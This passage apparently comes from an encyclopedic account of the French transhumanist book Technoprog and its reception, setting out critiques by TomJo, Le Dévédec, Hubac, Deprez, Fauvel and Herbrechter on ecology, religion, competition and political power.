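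The association's circle has also taken up the question of how humans should treat new forms of consciousness. OpenAgenda's *Café-Débat* (2026) announces a debate on this subject on 14 March 2026, with a poster labelled AFT67. The speaker was a secondary-school pupil who had published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI. The subject recalls the 2014 declaration's demand for the rights of all persons, "human or not", but inviting a speaker does not commit the association to his views.

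Work had not ended by late 2026, and Gazengel's example of medical diagnosis has held up better than his larger scenario. The Lifespan.io page on *artificial intelligence* describes a system built from a large language model and a network of software tools that outperformed human physicians on rare diseases. But doctors still examine and treat patients, and one such system does not support the declaration's claim that AI and robotics increasingly destroy more jobs than they create.

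AI has advanced much faster than Roux's scepticism suggested. Less than six years after his talk, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and programs that write essays, computer code and answers to difficult questions are now everyday tools. Roux was right to distrust anyone who assumes that a trend must continue. But AI did not need Moore's law to progress rapidly, and its progress has made his warning about strong AI far more pressing than his jibes at the Singularity would have led his audience to expect.

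## How French reviewers and critics received the book

*Technoprog* received hardly any critical attention. Web searches turn up no review in a French newspaper or academic journal, though one may exist in a print or subscription archive. The only favourable notice found is a summary that IEET posted in November 2016. It describes the contents without judging them, and Roux is affiliated with the institute, so it is closer to an announcement than a review.

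Reviewers were silent about *Technoprog* despite wide interest in transhumanism. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, called the subject fashionable and said that people had lost count of the broadcasts, special issues and books about it. He was reviewing a 2017 study by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, which he called the reference work on the subject, and he did not mention *Technoprog*. Perhaps reviewers passed over the book because it was a work of advocacy from an association of about a hundred members.

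Two critics responded to the book itself. TomJo, in 2016, and Nicolas Le Dévédec of the business school HEC Montréal, in 2021, each used a few lines from it in a wider attack on transhumanism, but neither reviewed it. Dorthe cites the book more often than either critic does, but as a source for his study of the movement.

### A direct response: TomJo's essay

Pièces et main d'œuvre published TomJo's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme* seven months after the book came out. TomJo grants that many transhumanists are left-wing, ecologist and feminist. He sets the libertarians aside and criticizes the "social-democratic" ones, whom he accuses of leading the transhumanist wolf into the green sheepfold. He also accuses them of offering adaptation to environmental damage instead of ending it, and of confusing technological progress with social progress.

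The accusation about the Greens rests partly on the book, from which TomJo takes the claim that most transhumanists are on the left. He adds that Coeurnelle held a seat as a Green and that Roux once belonged to a party called Alternative rouge et verte. He also quotes Roux and Coeurnelle as saying they want less suffering and more pleasure for themselves and, perhaps even more, for others. He calls them syrupy preachers, then turns to other advocates of moral enhancement. The accusation is accurate as a description, but neither man hid his politics or his transhumanism. Whether they harmed the Greens depends on whether the accusation about adaptation is correct.

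TomJo bases that accusation on a web article by Roux dated 11 April 2016, 24 days after the book's publication, and not on the book itself. Roux wrote there that transhumanists are willing to consider adapting some people's biology to other planets, and asked whether it would not be reasonable to start by adapting to the new conditions on this one. He would not rule out in advance any idea that could help bodies fit their environment. He added that, in the short or medium term, humans seemed to him "infinitely" more malleable than the planet. TomJo reads this as surrender, because he thinks Roux treats the damage as inevitable and leaves people nothing to do but adjust to it.

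The quoted lines don't go that far. Refusing to rule out adaptation is compatible with cutting pollution, and Coeurnelle did not sign the article. But there is a real danger here. Suppose, to take an example that is not TomJo's, that a factory's smoke makes 10,000 people ill. Filters would cost €50 million, while a treatment that made lungs resistant would cost €1,000 a person, or €10 million in all. An owner free to choose would pay for the treatment and let the smoke go on harming animals, crops and anyone who refused to be treated. The owner would choose the treatment because it is cheaper, not on principle, and only a law requiring filters would change the result. Technoprogressives favour regulation, so they could support such a law, but they would also have helped to make the cheaper option available.

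TomJo also places Roux in the tradition of social Darwinism, in which the weak and unadapted die. This is unfair, because Roux and Coeurnelle want treatments for everyone.

TomJo makes the accusation about progress at the end of the essay, in an appeal to ecologists, and quotes nothing from the book to support it. The book's subtitle puts transhumanism "in the service of" social progress, which implies that the two are different. A milder version of the accusation would be harder to answer, because people who mostly discuss technical solutions may well come to overrate them, even if they know that technical progress is not the same as social progress. In a 2020 article that Guillaume Fauvel quotes in *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail*, Roux concedes that transhumanists talk more, "and sometimes exclusively", about technical solutions, because these are what they add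 to the debate.

### The cancelled invitation to Primevère

According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Primevère fair invited Coeurnelle to speak in 2016, then withdrew the invitation after opponents protested. They call Primevère the largest ecological fair in France. Its programme had promised a much longer healthy life that would also be peaceful, happy, based on solidarity and respectful of the environment, "not in spite of, but thanks to" applications of science. This account comes from the opponents' side and does not include the organisers' reasons.

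The episode was a protest against a speaker, and the account does not mention the book, but the dispute shows how far the two camps disagreed about debate itself. AFT-Technoprog had given Besnier, a fierce critic, a prominent place at its first conference, whereas its opponents regarded the speaker's invitation as a danger in itself. They objected in the same way the following year, when the association helped to organise a forum on "good practices" in transhumanism at the university in Grenoble on 12 October 2017. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Le techno-gratin révèle (enfin) son transhumanisme* (2017) attacks the university for accepting the association as an organiser and not merely as a guest.

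### A second direct response: Le Dévédec on limits

Le Dévédec (2021), in *« Sans limites »*, quotes the book's conclusion (p. 218), where Roux and Coeurnelle write that humanity can secure its survival only by taking deliberate and responsible charge of its own evolution. Their stated aim is to be able to say one day that humanity's future "no longer has any known limit".

This passage supports TomJo's accusation better than anything TomJo quoted. The word "only" makes changing the species a condition of its survival, whereas the web article merely left the idea open. Even so, the passage is not a call for people to put up with pollution.

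Le Dévédec uses the passage for a different argument. Following the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, he distinguishes two modern ideals that people often confuse: autonomy, in which people decide together on the rules they live by, and mastery, in which they try to free themselves from nature by technical means. He places all transhumanism under mastery and argues that pursuing mastery undermines autonomy. He says technology transfers natural limits to a vast technical system rather than abolishing them. Everyone then depends on that system, and citizens have little control over it. For example, a person whose extra decades required a monthly injection would be less constrained by ageing but also less able to challenge the supplier.

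Public ownership would answer part of this, since voters can replace a government more easily than patients can replace a monopoly, but the dependence would remain. Roux's favourite question, whether humans have a fixed essence, does not help him here, because Le Dévédec also rejects the idea of a fixed human nature and criticises the conservatives who rely on it.

Le Dévédec goes too far when he says that even the most progressive transhumanists never seriously question capitalist growth. He calls the impossibility of infinite growth in a finite world a founding principle of political ecology, and Roux had accepted that principle in his 2015 essay on degrowth. Roux drew few policies from it, so a critic could fairly call his questioning thin. Le Dévédec also cites the opening of the association's ecological manifesto, where the association writes that *Homo sapiens* has probably always dreamed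 of "mastering" nature. The quotation marks are the association's own and may well indicate reservations about the word.

### Roux's reply to French critics

Roux answered French critics in general in his January 2017 talk, three months after TomJo's essay, without naming TomJo or Pièces et main d'œuvre. He complained that the critics describe the Californian movement of around 1980 and misunderstand its terms. To explain this, he said that the French are often suspicious of movements from America, and that critics guessed at the meanings of words such as "enhancement" and "cryonics" from etymology because French had no equivalents. He added that the growing power of the technology giants fascinated commentators, who developed a love-hate relationship with the most radical form of transhumanism.

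Most of this does not apply to TomJo, who set the libertarians aside and singled out Roux and Coeurnelle by name. Roux does have grounds to complain about the rest of the essay. TomJo spends pages on laboratory-grown steak, electrodes that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, and a Russian billionaire's plan for immortality by 2045. Roux proposed none of these, but readers could easily think he had to defend them all.

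Roux's complaint about vocabulary is only partly right. He blames French critics for taking "posthuman" to mean something that comes after humanity, but they did not invent that meaning. Deprez notes that some authors use "posthumanism" as a synonym for transhumanism, while others use it for a later state in which enhanced beings have nothing in common with present-day people.

Roux and TomJo disagree mainly about whether democracies can control technology. Roux thinks a society can adopt the technology and change the politics. For TomJo, reliance on technical experts is itself the political problem, whoever governs. When the essayist Luc Ferry writes that "we" will direct human evolution, TomJo asks whether that means the people or a caste of engineers. Roux and Coeurnelle should answer him too, since voters can decide to fund a gene therapy but very few of them can check that it is safe.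 However, few voters can check vaccines or bridges either, and democracies manage those tolerably well with inspectors, courts and independent experts. TomJo's argument would count against much of modern medicine, a conclusion most readers would find hard to accept, though perhaps he would not.

### General criticism: transhumanism as a religion

Roux spoke that day alongside Vincens Hubac, a Protestant pastor. Hubac does not cite *Technoprog*. He argues that transhumanism is a modern, atheist form of gnosis, the ancient doctrine that souls are imprisoned in a bad material world and can escape through secret knowledge. In his comparison, Ray Kurzweil and other theorists are the prophets, technoscience is the secret knowledge, immortality or a much longer life is the hope, and the Singularity begins the end times.

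The comparison with the Gnostics fits Kurzweil much better than Roux, who had just called the Singularity a spiritual doctrine. Roux had also rejected absolute immortality as a religious idea, arguing that a mind always depends on finite matter and so can never be sure of lasting forever. He thinks nothing exists except matter, which the Gnostics wanted to escape. Hubac also treats "transhumanism", "the Singularity" and "augmented man" as names for one movement. Roux's complaint about critics who know only the Californian version of transhumanism is justified here.

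Hubac's worry about death is more relevant to the book. He thinks people choose, love and reflect because their time is short, and that a life of several centuries would be boring. If technoprogressives achieved their goal, people would still die in accidents, but most of the time pressure he values would be gone. But his case is weak, because people who expect to live to 90 do not seem to choose less seriously than their ancestors who expected to die at 50.

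His conclusion is more generous than the comparison with gnosis suggests. He warns against rejecting transhumanism out of hand, asks for dialogue, and is glad that "Technoprog in France" raises the question of democracy. He seems to mean the association, so he is praising its politics rather than the book.

Pièces et main d'œuvre (2018) make a harsher version of the religious argument in an interview. They say a cult of progress has replaced religious dogma, and recall that Julian Huxley regarded eugenics as part of the religion of the future. Huxley's opinions are a good reason to ask who would decide which traits count as improvements, but they aren't evidence of what Roux and Coeurnelle want. The group's earlier satire, *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, is about the 2014 Paris conference, which predates the book.

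### General criticism: competition and work

Hottois comes closest to being a sympathetic philosopher in this debate. Deprez reports that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist but "seems" to adhere to technoprogressivism. Hottois holds that humans are technical beings by nature, that they have a right to modify themselves, and that the line between repair and improvement is fading. This is secondhand evidence that he supports the doctrine, and Deprez reports no opinion from him on *Technoprog*.

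Deprez objects that transhumanists overlook competition between individuals. They promise that everyone may refuse enhancement, but he argues that people are not really free to refuse it if they need it to get a job. He also says that their only answer to a two-speed society is enhancement for all.

Wider access can't solve the problem he describes. Imagine 100 equally able applicants for ten jobs, each with a 10% chance. If one of them takes a drug that improves concentration, her chance might rise to 50%. If all 100 take it, each is back at 10% and bears the side effects, though employers and society might benefit from better work. Free distribution would make the contest fair, but applicants would almost be forced to take the drug. The objection has much less force against longer healthy lives, because ten more good years are worth having even if everyone else gets them too. Roux and Coeurnelle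 would therefore do better to defend life extension and cognitive enhancement separately.

Fauvel turns the point about competition into a theory of capitalism. In *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail*, he argues that today's economy needs workers who keep investing in their own abilities. Enhancement would let companies profit twice, first from more productive workers and then from selling the improvements. It would also encourage people to transform themselves rather than society. He cites Roux's 2020 article, but the book is not in his bibliography.

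In that article Roux admits that most transhumanist organisations support no particular political tendency, and that politics has not been their main interest over four decades. Fauvel concludes that others can easily exploit democratic transhumanism for their own ends. Roux's admission is damaging for the movement as a whole, but less so for AFT-Technoprog, which had written a political commitment into its rules in 2017. Fauvel is less persuasive when he argues that prizing a long life reduces people to their biology. Roux calls life the condition of every freedom, and a person may want to live longer in order to act politically.

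Fauvel also accepts that technology is not inevitably linked to exploitation, and that a society could direct it towards other ends. Roux and Coeurnelle would agree, but they differ from him over whether those ends could ever include enhancement.

### General criticism: transhumanism in power

By 2025 some critics were treating transhumanism as a present political force rather than a prophecy. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, Herbrechter (2025) writes that it is "désormais au pouvoir" ("now in power"), referring to Elon Musk and the American government. He describes a mixture of neoliberal economics, far-right populism and euphoria about technology. He thinks opposing it may be even more urgent than dealing with the climate crisis.

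Herbrechter's charge does not describe technoprogressive doctrine, which opposes at least the first two parts of the mixture. Roux had made a similar observation about the Silicon Valley giants eight years earlier. But the charge does count against Roux's optimism about the movement. If Herbrechter is even roughly right, the technoprogressives' lead over libertarians in the world association had little effect on who acquired power. A programme that relies on governments to share technology faces a serious problem when the people who own the technology also take part in government.
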